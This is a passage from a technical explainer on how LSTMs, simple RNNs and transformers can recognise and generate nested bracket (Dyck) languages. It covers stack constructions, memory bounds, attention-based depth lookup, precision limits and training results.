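Hewitt and colleagues perform both shifts at every step and discard one result. They double the state to 2mk units and divide it into a push half and a pop half. At each step, W fills the push half with the stack as it would look after an open bracket, and the pop half with the stack as it would look after a close bracket. The token then sets the half that doesn't match it to zero. Since one half is always empty, W can read the current stack at the next step by adding the halves.

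The zeroing works through the squashing function σ, which they use here in place of tanh. Let β be a number so large that σ(β) rounds to 1 and σ(−β) rounds to 0, and let u be the 0 or 1 that should end up in a given unit if its half is the right one. The weights are set so that the unit's total input is

$$\beta(2u-1)\ \text{ in the right half}, \qquad \beta(2u-3)\ \text{ in the wrong half}$$

An open bracket adds −2β to the input of every unit in the pop half, and a close bracket adds −2β to the input of every unit in the push half. In the half that matches the token, the input is β when u is 1 and −β when u is 0, so σ returns u exactly. In the other half, the input is −β or −3β, and σ returns 0 either way.

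Here is the network for Dyck-(2,3), which has 12 units, reading `([()])`:

| Token read | Half in use | Slot 1 (top) | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | push | `(` | empty | empty |
| `[` | push | `[` | `(` | empty |
| `(` | push | `(` | `[` | `(` |
| `)` | pop | `[` | `(` | empty |
| `]` | pop | `(` | empty | empty |
| `)` | pop | empty | empty | empty |

The first `(` moves from slot 1 to slot 3 and back, changing halves along the way, so no single unit represents it the whole time it is open. The network also has no counter unit, but the depth equals the number of occupied slots.

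### An LSTM that leaves the brackets where they are

The LSTM construction needs mk units, half as many, because its gates let it change one slot without changing the others. The bottom of the stack is in slot 1, and each new bracket goes into the first free slot after the current top. Stored brackets don't move, but the top can be in any of the m slots, so the network has to track its position.

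The LSTM stores the entire stack in its cell $c_t$. Its hidden state $h_t$ contains only the top slot, in its proper position, with zeros everywhere else. The gates at the next step receive $h_t$ and the new token but not the cell, so they locate the top of the stack by the position of the nonzero slot.

When an open bracket arrives, the candidate $\tilde c_t$ contains a copy of it for each of the m slots. The input gate is 1 only for the first free slot, so only that slot stores the bracket. The forget gate is 1 for every slot, which preserves the brackets already stored.

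When a close bracket arrives, the candidate and the input gate are 0, so nothing new enters. The forget gate is 0 for the top slot and 1 for the others, which erases only the top slot.

After either operation, the output gate is 0 for every slot below the new top, which keeps those brackets out of $h_t$. It is 1 for the top slot and for the empty slots above it, which contain only zeros and so add nothing to $h_t$.

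Every one of these gates compares a small sum with zero. If we leave out a common scaling factor, the sums for slot j are:

| Gate | Starts at | Changes | Gate is at 1 when the sum is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | 1.5 | −1 if slot j was the top; −1 if the token is a close bracket | always, except when erasing the top |
| Input, slot 1 | −0.5 | +1 if the token is an open bracket; −1 if the stack was not empty | open bracket on an empty stack |
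| Input, other slots | −1.5 | +1 if the token is an open bracket; +1 if slot j−1 was the top | open bracket, and slot j is the first free one |
| Output | 0.5 | +1 if the token is a close bracket; −1 if the top was slot j or j+1; −2 if it was further up | slot j is not below the new top |

No sum is ever closer to zero than 0.5, so a large scaling factor pushes every gate to exactly 0 or 1.

The output gate is harder to set than the others because it has to hide everything below the new top, but the network computes it from the old $h_{t-1}$, before the stack has changed. This is possible because the top moves by only one slot at a time. Suppose the stack is `([`, with the top in slot 2. If the next symbol is a close bracket, the output sum for slot 1 is 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, so the `(` in slot 1 becomes visible as the `[` above it is erased. If the next symbol is an open bracket, the sum is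 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and slot 1 stays hidden.

The same string as before now goes through the LSTM for Dyck-(2,3), which has six units:

| Token read | Gate action | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Visible in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | input opens slot 1 | `(` | empty | empty | `(` in slot 1 |
| `[` | input opens slot 2 | `(` | `[` | empty | `[` in slot 2 |
| `(` | input opens slot 3 | `(` | `[` | `(` | `(` in slot 3 |
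| `)` | forget clears slot 3 | `(` | `[` | empty | `[` in slot 2 |
| `]` | forget clears slot 2 | `(` | empty | empty | `(` in slot 1 |
| `)` | forget clears slot 1 | empty | empty | empty | nothing |

The candidate in this network depends only on the token, so all the recurrent processing is in the gates. *Code implementing Simple RNN and LSTM constructions that generate Dyck-(k,m)* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) builds either network for a chosen depth and any power-of-two number of bracket types, and prints its weight matrices.

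An LSTM stack of this kind is much less sensitive to small errors than an LSTM counter, because it only has to preserve which units are on, not an exact quantity. A forget gate of 0.9999, which ruins a deep count, reduces a stored bracket only from 1 to about 0.90 over 1,000 tokens. The loss depends only on how long the bracket has been stored, and 0.90 is still on the correct side of every threshold in the table above.

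The two constructions also store the stack in different places. In the simple network, a probe on the hidden state can recover the full stack. In the LSTM, the hidden state $h_t$ contains only the type of the top bracket and, through the position of its slot, the depth. The older brackets are stored in the cell, so a researcher who examined only $h_t$ would wrongly conclude that this LSTM does not remember them.

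### From the stack to a prediction

To turn its stack into probabilities for the next token, the network uses a final layer that gives each possible token a score. The score of a close bracket of type i starts at −0.5 and gains 1 if the top of the stack has type i. The score of an open bracket starts at 0.5 and loses 1 if slot m is occupied, which means the stack is full. The score of the end-of-string token also starts at 0.5 and loses 1 if there is anything on the stack. Every permitted token therefore scores 0.5 and every forbidden one −0.5.

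Scaling up the scores widens the gap between the probabilities. Hewitt and colleagues make each permitted token at least ten times as probable as any forbidden one, and use a threshold of 1/(2(k+1)). After the string `([` in Dyck-(2,3), the next token may be `(`, `[` or `]`, but not `)` or the end-of-string token. With a factor of exactly ten, the permitted tokens get about 31% each and the forbidden ones about 3% each, so the threshold of 1/6 (about 17%) separates them.

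Neither network checks that a close bracket matches the open bracket it removes. If `)` arrived after `([`, both would erase the `[`. Generation does not require the check because the network has already given that `)` a probability below the threshold, which excludes the string. A recogniser would need extra units to record the error, as a counting recogniser does.

### Fewer units for each bracket

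A slot with one unit per bracket type needs 128 units for 128 types, though seven binary digits are enough to number them all. The natural next step is to give each of the k types a binary code of ⌈log₂ k⌉ digits (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up) and store one digit per unit.

Plain binary codes cause two problems. One bracket type would have the code 00…0, which looks the same as an empty slot. Also, a final layer that just adds up matching 1s can't distinguish a code from another that has all the same 1s plus others. For example, it gives the type with code 01 the same score whether the slot contains 01 or 11.

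Hewitt and colleagues fix both by storing each code together with its complement, in which every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 a 0. The code 01 is stored as 01 10, and 11 as 11 00. To score a type, the final layer compares its code and complement with the contents of the top slot, and the sum

$$\sum_{\ell} p_\ell\, q_\ell \;+\; \sum_{\ell} (1-p_\ell)(1-q_\ell)$$

counts the digits on which the two codes p and q agree. Write L for ⌈log₂ k⌉. The sum is L for the right type and at most L − 1 for any other.

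Each slot also gets L − 1 constant units, which are on whenever the slot is occupied and subtract L − 1 from the score. The right type then scores 1 and the others 0 or less, just as with one unit per type, so the rest of the final layer does not change. In the LSTM these units hold −1, so a slot's values add up to 1 whatever bracket it contains, and the gate sums in the table above still work. The simple network's units cannot be negative, so its constant units hold 1 and the final layer subtracts them.

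A slot now takes 3L − 1 units, and the totals are

$$\text{simple network: } 6m\lceil\log_2 k\rceil - 2m, \qquad \text{LSTM: } 3m\lceil\log_2 k\rceil - m$$

For 100,000 bracket types and a depth limit of 3, the LSTM needs 150 units, which is small by the standards of networks that people train. The binary code saves units only when there are many types. At k = 4, a slot takes 5 units with the binary code and 4 with one unit per type. At k = 8, both take 8 units, and at k = 128, the binary code takes 20 instead of 128.

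### How little memory could be enough

Hewitt and colleagues show that even a better-designed network could not work with far fewer units. Their counting argument is much like the one that rules out counter machines for Dyck-2.

With k bracket types, there are $k^m$ strings of m open brackets, and each produces a different stack. A network with d units of p bits each has at most $2^{dp}$ states. If $2^{dp} < k^m$, two different strings w and w′ must leave the network in the same state.

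Now add the close brackets that correctly finish w. The result belongs to the language. Adding the same close brackets to w′ gives a string that does not, because w′ differs from w in at least one place, and the bracket there gets the wrong partner. But the network was in the same state after w and w′, so it assigns the same probabilities to everything that follows. It cannot accept one ending and refuse the other. A network that generates Dyck-(k,m) must therefore satisfy

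$$2^{dp} \ge k^m, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad dp \ge m\log_2 k$$

The proof does not depend on how the network updates its state, so it applies to any device that reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size vector forward, even one with unlimited computing power at each step. It does not apply to a transformer in the same way, because it can still access the vectors of earlier tokens.

For k = 8 and m = 10, the bound is 10 × 3 = 30 bits. (Including stacks that are not full raises it to 31, since there are slightly more than 2³⁰ stacks in total.) The LSTM construction uses 3 × 10 × 3 − 10 = 80 units, and each cell value is always one of two numbers, so it uses 80 bits, less than three times the minimum. The ratio stays below three at any nesting depth when k is a power of two, and Hewitt and colleagues call the memory optimal in this sense.

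The comparison assumes that each unit holds one bit, but real networks usually store each unit as a 32-bit number. At that precision, the 30-bit bound allows a single unit, far fewer than the 80 in the construction. The theorem describes how the number of units grows as k and m increase and the precision stays fixed. It does not imply that an LSTM with 79 units must fail on Dyck-(8,10), and a trained network that packs more than one bit into a unit could use fewer units than the formula gives.

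Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this efficiency helps explain why recurrent networks do so well with the syntax of human language, where nesting is common but shallow. *A Theoretical Result on the Inductive Bias of RNN Language Models* (Svete, Chan and Cotterell, 2024), however, argues that the construction is not specific to nesting, and extends it to a larger class of language models in which the stack is still bounded but the update rule is more general. The push half of the simple network makes this plausible. Used on its own, it moves everything down one slot at every token and drops whatever falls off the end, so it remembers the last m tokens with just as few units and no nesting. The storage takes few units because the state splits into parts that the network can update separately, and hierarchical languages are only one kind that allows this.

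### A whole stack in one number

If precision is unlimited, the number of units hardly matters, because the digits of a single number can serve as the stack. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* starts with a simple binary version. An open round bracket halves the number s, which puts a 0 directly after the binary point and shifts the older digits one place to the right. An open square bracket halves s and adds ½, which puts a 1 there instead. A close bracket doubles s and removes the first digit. This version has a flaw: an open round bracket on an empty stack leaves s at 0, so the new stack cannot be distinguished from an empty one.

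The full version avoids this by using base 2k + 1 and only the even digits from 2 to 2k. For two bracket types the base is 5, with the digit 2 for `(` and 4 for `[`:

$$s \to \frac{s+2}{5}\ \text{ for } (\,, \qquad s \to \frac{s+4}{5}\ \text{ for } [\,, \qquad s \to 5s-2\ \text{ for } )\,, \qquad s \to 5s-4\ \text{ for } ]$$

Here it is on the string from before:

| Token read | Value of s | Digits in base 5 |
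|---|---|---|
| `(` | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| `[` | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| `(` | 0.576 | 0.242 |
| `)` | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| `]` | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| `)` | 0 | 0 |

The first digit is the top of the stack. A value from 0.4 up to 0.6 means a round bracket, and a value from 0.8 up to 1 means a square one. The unused digits leave gaps between these ranges.

A simple network has to divide by 5 for an open bracket and multiply by 5 for a close bracket, but it has only one matrix for both. It therefore uses one unit to compute the result of a push and another to compute the result of a pop, and the token adds a large negative number to whichever unit does not apply. Hewitt and colleagues used the same solution for slots a year later. Four more units detect a mismatched close bracket and record it. With unlimited precision, these six units are enough to recognise Dyck-k for any number of bracket types and any depth.

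Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that networks whose units hold fractions with unlimited precision can simulate any Turing machine, and that about 1,000 units are enough to simulate a universal one. Two stacks can replace a Turing machine's tape, because one can hold everything to the left of the current position and the other everything to the right. A network can therefore simulate a Turing machine if it can encode stacks as numbers and run for an unlimited number of steps.

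On ordinary hardware the digits run out quickly. In base 5 each bracket uses about 2.3 bits, and a 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits for its digits, so it has room for about ten brackets. Here is how the different methods compare for 8 bracket types and a depth limit of 10:

| Method | Units for the stack | Bits needed per unit |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per possible stack | over 1.2 billion | 1 |
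| Simple network with slots | 160 | 1 |
| LSTM with slots | 80 | 1 |
| Stack as a fraction | 2 | about 41 |

The fraction is also more fragile than the slots. Two stacks of ten brackets that differ only at the bottom can be as little as one part in a trillion apart, while in the slot networks they differ by a full unit. The oscillating networks of the 1990s had the same weakness. Training is unlikely to find a long fraction, but a short one is more plausible, and a trained network could keep two or three brackets in the digits of one hidden unit.

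### What LSTMs of this size learn

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist. *The Unreasonable Syntactic Expressivity of RNNs*, a less technical account of the same work, states that the proof does not show that recurrent networks "learn to do this". Hewitt and colleagues therefore added a short study in 2020, in which they gave LSTMs exactly as many units as the formula specifies and trained them to predict the next token.

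The experiments used 2, 8, 32 and 128 bracket types, with depth limits of 3 and 5. A random process generated the strings, opening or closing a bracket with equal probability whenever the stack was neither empty nor full. Training strings had up to 84 tokens for depth 3 and up to 180 for depth 5, so the longest ones could fill and empty the stack about three times. This was meant to keep the networks from relying on shortcuts, such as remembering the first bracket of a string to predict the last. The test strings were longer than any in training, up to twice the maximum training length.

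To focus the scoring on memory, Hewitt and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the right close bracket received more than 80% of the probability that the network gave to all close brackets. They calculated the success rate for each distance between an open bracket and its partner, then averaged the rates so that rare distant pairs carried as much weight as common nearby ones. With 20 million training tokens, the median error over three runs was below 10⁻⁴ for every combination of k and m.

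The sizes of the networks, and the share of possible stacks that the 20 million training tokens contained, were as follows:

| Bracket types | Units, depth 3 | Units, depth 5 | Possible stacks seen in training | Test stacks seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 24 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 42 | 70 | 15% | 58% |
| 128 | 60 | 100 | 0.03% | 31% |

The bottom row gives the strongest evidence that the network did not just memorise stacks. With 128 bracket types and a depth limit of 5, there are more than 34 billion possible stacks, and most of those in the test strings had never appeared in training. The network still closed their brackets correctly. If it had learned a separate, arbitrary pattern of activity for each stack, it would have had no pattern for the new ones, so it must have learned something about brackets and their positions that it could recombine.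 The evidence is weaker for the smaller languages because their training data contained every stack, so the network could have memorised them all.

Hewitt and colleagues did not establish that the trained LSTMs use stack slots. They only "speculate" that the networks perform stack-like operations, and they leave the question to future work. A network could instead store the bracket at each level as a pattern across all its units, with overlapping patterns for different levels, and generalise to new stacks just as well. It could also encode several brackets in the digits of a few units' values. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a causal test on single stored brackets, which the study did not include.

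The test also covered less than the definition of generation requires. It did not score whether the networks detected when the stack was full or when the string could end, because a counter can solve both and LSTMs are known to count. It extended the length of the strings but not their depth, so it did not measure how the networks perform at a sixth level of nesting.

The formula helps explain why the LSTMs of Suzgun and colleagues failed on Dyck-2. With two bracket types it gives 2m units, so their four units are enough for a depth of 2. Their strings had no depth limit, and only a small minority of strings with more than a few brackets stay that shallow. Ten pairs of brackets can nest in 16,796 ways, of which only 512 never go deeper than two. The formula does not make failure inevitable, since real units hold more than one bit and four of them could in principle store a deeper stack. But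 the 2020 networks had six units for a depth of 3 and ten for a depth of 5. They also trained on up to 20 million tokens, compared with at most half a million in 2019, and were not scored on an all-or-nothing basis.

To track unlimited depth, a recurrent network needs memory outside its state. *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (2019) describes recurrent networks with an external memory, in some cases a stack, that learned several Dyck languages with more than one bracket type from limited data. With this memory, the network no longer has to fit the unclosed brackets into a fixed number of units, and the bound of m log₂ k bits applies to the network and memory together.

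## How attention computes depth and finds the open bracket

In 2021, Yao and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer for Dyck-(k,m). Its first layer computes the depth at every position directly from the brackets, and its second uses those depths to find the most recent unclosed bracket. This construction is the strongest evidence that transformers can handle nesting without carrying a count or stack forward from token to token.

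### Depth as an average

The first layer needs one head with uniform attention. Open brackets have the value +1 and close brackets −1, so the values up to position i add up to the depth $d_i$. But attention outputs an average, not a sum:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} v_j = \frac{d_i}{i}$$

Here is the result for the string `([](`:

| Position | Token | Value | Depth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
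| 1 | `(` | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | `[` | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | `]` | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | `(` | +1 | 2 | 1/2 |

The average depends on both depth and position. Positions 1 and 2 have the same average even though their depths differ, and position 3 has a different average from position 1 although both are at the same depth.

Dividing the depth by the position does no harm for Dyck-1, because the network only needs to distinguish positive, zero and negative depths, and the division never changes the sign. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, used this to construct a transformer for any shuffle of Dyck-1 languages, with a separate average for each bracket type. With r bits of precision, the construction works up to a length that grows exponentially with r.

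A recogniser must also reject strings such as `())(`, where the depth falls below zero and then recovers. An LSTM needs an extra unit for this. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of methods for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, uses a second averaging layer instead. On `())(`, the first layer's averages are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0. The feed-forward network makes negative averages positive and sets the rest to zero, which gives 0, 0, 1/3 and 0. The second layer averages these to 1/12 at the last position, where a correct string gives exactly zero.

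Such signals get weaker as strings get longer. Yang and colleagues calculate that at length n, the final depth signal can be as small as 1/n and the error signal as small as 1/n² without being zero. A transformer with fixed weights therefore cannot turn them into a clear yes or no at every length. Either something outside the network must check for an exact zero, or the weights must be chosen for a maximum length.

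### From an average to an angle

To find the top of the stack, the network has to compare depths at different positions, so it must undo the division. It also has to work around the fact that attention scores are dot products, because multiplying two plain numbers does not give the highest score when they are equal. If the query is 2, a key of 3 scores 6 and a key of 2 scores only 4.

Yao and colleagues solve both problems by turning the depth into a direction. At each position, the feed-forward network forms a pair of numbers:

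$$\left(\frac{m+2-d_i}{i},\; \frac{d_i}{i}\right)$$

Calculating the first number takes 1/i as well as the average, and the network can get 1/i from another attention head or from the position code. Think of the pair as an arrow on a flat surface. Both numbers have the same divisor, so a larger i makes the arrow shorter but does not turn it. Its angle depends only on the depth:

$$\theta(d) = \arctan\!\left(\frac{d}{m+2-d}\right)$$

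Layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, then removes the differences in length by subtracting the mean of a vector's entries and dividing by their standard deviation. The network places each number next to its negative, so the mean is zero and the standard deviation is proportional to the length of the arrow. Dividing by it leaves the cosine and sine of the angle and their negatives, up to a constant factor, and a ReLU then sets the negatives to zero.

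With a depth limit of m = 3, the angles are:

| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0° | 14.0° | 33.7° | 56.3° | 76.0° |
| Cosine | 1 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Sine | 0 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

In the string `([](`, position 1 has the vector (4, 1) and position 2 has (1.5, 1). The second entry is the average that made the two positions look alike, but the vectors point in different directions, at 14.0° and 33.7°. Position 3 has (4/3, 1/3), which points the same way as the vector at position 1 and is a third as long. Position 4 has (0.75, 0.5), which points the same way as the vector at position 2 and is half as long. Normalisation removes these differences in length, so positions at the same depth end up with the same vector.

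The table includes depth 4, one more than the limit, because Yao and colleagues place a start token before the string and count it as an open bracket, which raises every depth by one. The worked example leaves out the start token.

### The depth lookup

The stack top is always the latest open bracket with the same depth as the current position. If the current depth is 2, for example, the stack top is the bracket that last raised the depth from 1 to 2. Any earlier bracket that did so has already been closed, because the depth had to return to 1 before it could rise to 2 again.

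The second layer searches for this bracket by giving each visible position j the score

$$\text{score}(i,j) = 20m^2\,\cos\big(\theta(d_i)-\theta(d_j)\big) + 2\,o_j + \frac{j}{n}$$

where $o_j$ is 1 for an open bracket and 0 for a close bracket, and n is the length of the input. The cosine is the dot product of the two depth vectors. It is 1 when the depths are equal and lower by more than 1/(10m²) when they are not, so after multiplication by 20m² a wrong depth costs more than 2 points. A close bracket loses 2 points as well. The last term never exceeds 1, so it cannot make up for either loss. It only decides between open brackets at the right depth, in favour of the latest.

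At position 4 of `([](`, where the depth is 2, the scores for m = 3 and n = 4 are:

| Position | Token | Depth | Depth term | Open-bracket term | Position term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 169.51 | 2 | 0.25 | 171.76 |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | 180 | 2 | 0.50 | 182.50 |
| 3 | `]` | 1 | 169.51 | 0 | 0.75 | 170.26 |
| 4 | `(` | 2 | 180 | 2 | 1.00 | 183.00 |

Position 4 scores highest, which is correct because its own bracket is now at the top of the stack. The `[` at position 2 has the same depth, but the `]` has already closed it, and it scores lower only because of the position term. At position 3, where the depth is 1, the highest score is 182.25 for the `(` at position 1. Position 3 itself has the right depth but contains a close bracket, so it scores only 180.75.

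An ordinary softmax would not separate the two highest scores well enough. With scores of 183 and 182.5, it gives 62% of the weight to the correct bracket and 38% to the wrong one. In longer strings the difference can be as small as 2/n, which would make the weights almost equal. Yao and colleagues therefore use hard attention for this head, which takes only the vector with the highest score. For another construction, they note that softmax can imitate hard attention if the scores are multiplied by a factor that grows slightly faster than n.

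The retrieved vector contains the type of the open bracket, and the last feed-forward network allows the matching close bracket. It also allows every open bracket unless the depth has reached the limit. When no brackets are open, the lookup finds the start token, which means the string may end. For 8 bracket types, each token's vector needs about seven numbers apart from working space: three binary digits for the type, one for whether the bracket is open, one for the position and two for the depth. This count doesn't depend on the depth limit.

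### What an error would do

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer does not carry an error in depth from one position to the next. If an LSTM's counter unit is increased by 1 after the second bracket, every later count will be too high by 1, because each count starts from the one before. If the transformer's depth vector at position 2 is wrong, positions 3 and 4 still get the right depths, because they compute them from the brackets. The error can only affect lookups that start at position 2 or that compare their own depth with the depth at position 2.

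A transformer can also compute the depth at every position at the same time. But each position attends to all the earlier ones, so the running time grows with the square of the string's length, whereas a recurrent network's grows linearly.

The transformer still relies on memory, because its second layer needs the bracket type and depth stored at each earlier position. But each position stores these only for its own token, and later brackets don't change them. A close bracket therefore doesn't remove the open bracket it matches. In `([](`, the `[` keeps its depth after it is closed, and the lookup skips it because the final `(` is a more recent open bracket at the same depth.

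### Cancelling pairs from the inside out

Yao and colleagues also describe a transformer that recognises Dyck-(k,m) without computing depth. It works like crossing out adjacent pairs of matching brackets on paper, then crossing out the pairs that this makes adjacent, and so on.

Each token has one bit that records whether it has found its partner and another that records an error. In every layer, one head finds the nearest unmatched token to the left and another finds the nearest to the right. The left-hand head scores each earlier token by dividing its position by n, then subtracts 1 if the token already has a partner. Unmatched tokens therefore always score higher than matched ones, and the nearest unmatched token scores highest. An open bracket then checks its neighbour on the right, and a close bracket its neighbour on the left. If the two are an open and a close bracket, both become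 matched if their types agree and both record an error if they don't; otherwise nothing changes.

On `([()])`, the first layer matches the inner `()`, the second matches the square brackets and the third matches the outer pair. On `([)]`, the first layer marks the `[` and the `)` as errors. After m such layers, a final layer checks whether any token has an error or still lacks a partner. This also enforces the depth limit without counting, because a string nested m + 1 deep still has unmatched brackets after m layers.

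The layer in which a pair disappears depends on how much is nested inside it, not on its own depth. In `()(())`, the first pair disappears in the first layer and the outer pair of the second group disappears in the second layer, although both are at depth 1. Two transformers can therefore recognise the same brackets while storing different quantities.

This method takes m + 1 layers for a depth limit of m, so a limit of 10 requires eleven. It also requires attention to later tokens, which the mask for next-token prediction hides. Yao and colleagues adapt it to prediction by adding a token at the end of the visible string, and that version does count the depth at the added token.

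Later constructions also work from the inside out. Yang and colleagues give a full construction for Dyck-(1,2) and extend it to more types and greater depths. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider class of grammars, those with a fixed number of levels and no rule that can lead back to its own symbol. The paper's transformers build a sentence's structure from the bottom up, and the number of layers grows in proportion to the number of levels in the grammar.

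The attention weights in these networks depend only on the positions of tokens, not their identities. The networks therefore can't use attention to look up the top of the stack by depth, because its position depends on which brackets came before. Nandakumar and colleagues compensate by adding neurons in proportion to the number of tree shapes the grammar can produce. For bracket strings, the number of neurons would grow exponentially with length, because the number of possible nestings does.

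### What the network must know about position

Both constructions by Yao and colleagues use i/n as the code for position i. Each position gets its own number, and later positions get larger ones, so a single attention score can favour later positions. The sines and cosines of the original transformer also identify positions but have no such simple order. In experiments in 2021 on Dyck-(8,10), networks with at least two layers were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on, whether they coded position as a single rising number, with sines and cosines, or with learned codes. On strings up to twice as long, only the networks using the single rising number stayed almost perfect.

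Yao and colleagues also prove that hard-attention transformers need bits of precision that grow at least as fast as log n to recognise Dyck-(k,2), even with one bracket type. This requirement is modest in practice, since 13 bits are enough to number 6,000 positions.

Bhattamishra and colleagues pointed out that a depth limit creates a problem for a masked transformer with no position code or start token. When it reads `(((`, every visible vector is the same, so any weighted average of them is that same vector. The output is therefore identical at all three positions, and the network cannot tell when it has reached the limit, which makes the depth-limited language impossible for it. Unlimited Dyck-1 avoids this problem because another open bracket is always allowed, but a finite-precision recurrent network can handle the language only with a depth limit.

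Position codes remove the obstacle in principle, but in 2020 they did not help much in training. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on strings with a depth limit of 2. The transformers got 74.6% of strings right at the lengths they had trained on and 3.1% at greater lengths, while LSTMs got every string right in both ranges. The transformers in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) solved Dyck-1 with depth capped at 4, so the earlier failure probably came from the training or the choice of codes rather than the architecture.

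A start token can replace a position code. In *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, Hayakawa and Sato (2024) use a start token and a mask to determine the position. Under uniform attention, the start token receives a weight of 1/2 at the first bracket, 1/3 at the second and 1/4 at the third. Their first layer uses this weight to compute an angle that serves as a position code. The second layer computes the depth, and the third does the depth lookup. These three layers generate Dyck-k with no limit on depth, and the width grows only with log k.

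The construction for recognising Dyck-k uses five layers. Two of them compute the depth and the depth plus one, because the depth at a close bracket is one lower than at its matching open bracket. In `()`, for example, the depth is 1 at the open bracket and 0 at the close bracket. The fourth layer matches each close bracket with the nearest open bracket at the right depth, and the fifth checks that no match failed and that the final depth is zero.

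Hayakawa and Sato can also do without the start token, but their network then needs more layers, seven in total, and generates only strings whose first two tokens differ. This condition has a geometric explanation if all token vectors are equally long. At the first position, the average is just that token's own vector. From the second position on, it includes at least two different vectors, which always makes it shorter. The network can therefore identify the first position by the length of the average, unless the string starts with two identical tokens.

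They also trained transformers to generate Dyck-8 strings of up to 700 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 840. Models with position codes were more accurate at the trained lengths, but their accuracy fell sharply on the longer strings, while that of models without codes fell only slightly. The start token made no noticeable difference, unlike in an earlier experiment reported in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020).

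Network size grows much faster with the number of bracket types, k, for shuffles than for Dyck-k. Hayakawa and Sato prove that the width of a network that generates shuffles must grow at least as fast as k/log k. Dyck-k allows at most one close bracket at a time, so there are k + 1 possible answers, including none, while a shuffle may allow any combination of close brackets, giving $2^k$ possible answers. A final layer that draws k dividing lines through a space of width w can separate only about $k^w$ regions, so w must be at least about k/log₂ k to separate all $2^k$ answers. Shuffles are easier than Dyck-k for a recurrent network because counters suffice, but a transformer that generates strings needs less width for Dyck-k because the depth lookup reduces the whole history to a single bracket.

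### Nesting without a depth limit

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved two results that seem to conflict with these constructions. One is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads cannot recognise even Dyck-1 at every length if it uses hard attention, where each head reads a single position.

For a given attention head, some tokens can reach the highest scores if they take particular values. Hahn's proof fixes a few tokens at those values, so the head attends to one of them whatever the other tokens are. The proof does this for all the heads in the first layer at once, then for each later layer in turn. The output then depends on only a bounded number of the free tokens, however long the string is, even though the proof has fixed only a small fraction of the string.

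To apply this to Dyck-1, he makes the first fifth of the string all open brackets and the last fifth all close brackets, then fixes at most about another tenth so that the attention heads attend to fixed tokens. The remaining free tokens can still make the string balanced or unbalanced. Since the network's answer depends on only a few of them, it must be wrong on some strings.

The proof does not apply to averaging. When several positions tie for the highest score, a head in Hahn's model picks the first one, so it cannot use the uniform attention that the counting method of Bhattamishra and colleagues requires. The proof does not apply to bounded depth either. Hahn notes that his argument does not cover languages in which a few tokens can be enough to make a string incorrect, and in Dyck-(k,m) a run of m + 1 open brackets is enough. In particular, a string whose first fifth is all open brackets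 exceeds the depth limit once it is long enough.

The other result concerns soft attention, the kind that real transformers use. Changing any one token except the last changes the network's final vector by at most a constant divided by n. In a long Dyck-2 string that ends in a close bracket and still has a bracket open, changing the top of the stack from round to square also changes which close bracket is correct. The final vector changes very little, so the network must assign almost the same probabilities in both cases and can't give the correct bracket a high probability in both. As n grows, the network's average loss stays above the best possible by at least a fixed amount.

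This limits the network's confidence but doesn't limit its accuracy. If the network always gives the right close bracket a probability of 50.1% and the wrong one 49.9%, it has perfect close-bracket accuracy, but its loss is almost as high as if it had guessed. Hahn explains that proving equally strong limits on accuracy for soft attention would settle a major open problem in computational complexity. Bhattamishra and colleagues add that the theorems concern very long strings and may not matter at practical lengths.

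Yao and colleagues use layer normalisation to get around the soft-attention result. The proof of that result assumes that no operation in the network can magnify small differences without limit. But layer normalisation scales the shrinking arrows back up to full length, which can magnify a difference by a factor that grows with n. They extend the two-layer construction to unlimited Dyck-k by replacing m with n in the formula for the angle, so that every depth up to n has its own direction. The directions are then so close together that the position term must shrink from j/n to j/n³ to avoid outweighing the differences between them. The network also needs n as an input, and Yao and colleagues warn that training may not find this solution.

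Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic sets a much earlier limit than the theory does. In the unlimited version, the leading scores are about 22, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000002 apart. The scores of two open brackets at the same depth can differ by as little as 2/n³, which falls below that spacing once n passes about 100, so the network could no longer tell which bracket came later. By the same calculation, the version for m = 3 could handle about 130,000 tokens if every earlier step is exact. Hayakawa and Sato likewise assume unlimited precision for their unbounded construction and leave open whether actual number formats could support it. In practice, then, the lookup works only up to some depth and length, like a stack in a recurrent network, but it is limited by the precision of the scores rather than the number of slots.

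### Attention in trained networks

The constructions show that suitable weights can carry out the method, but not that training produces such weights. Two studies from 2020 found the two halves of the method in different trained networks.

Bhattamishra and colleagues found the averaging in small transformers they trained on 10,000 strings of up to 50 tokens. They counted a test string as correct only if every prediction in it was correct. On the shuffle of two bracket types, a transformer with a mask but no position codes got 100% of strings right at lengths of 51 to 100 and 93.0% at 101 to 150. With the standard position codes, it got 85.2% and 63.3%, probably because training had not covered the codes for later positions.

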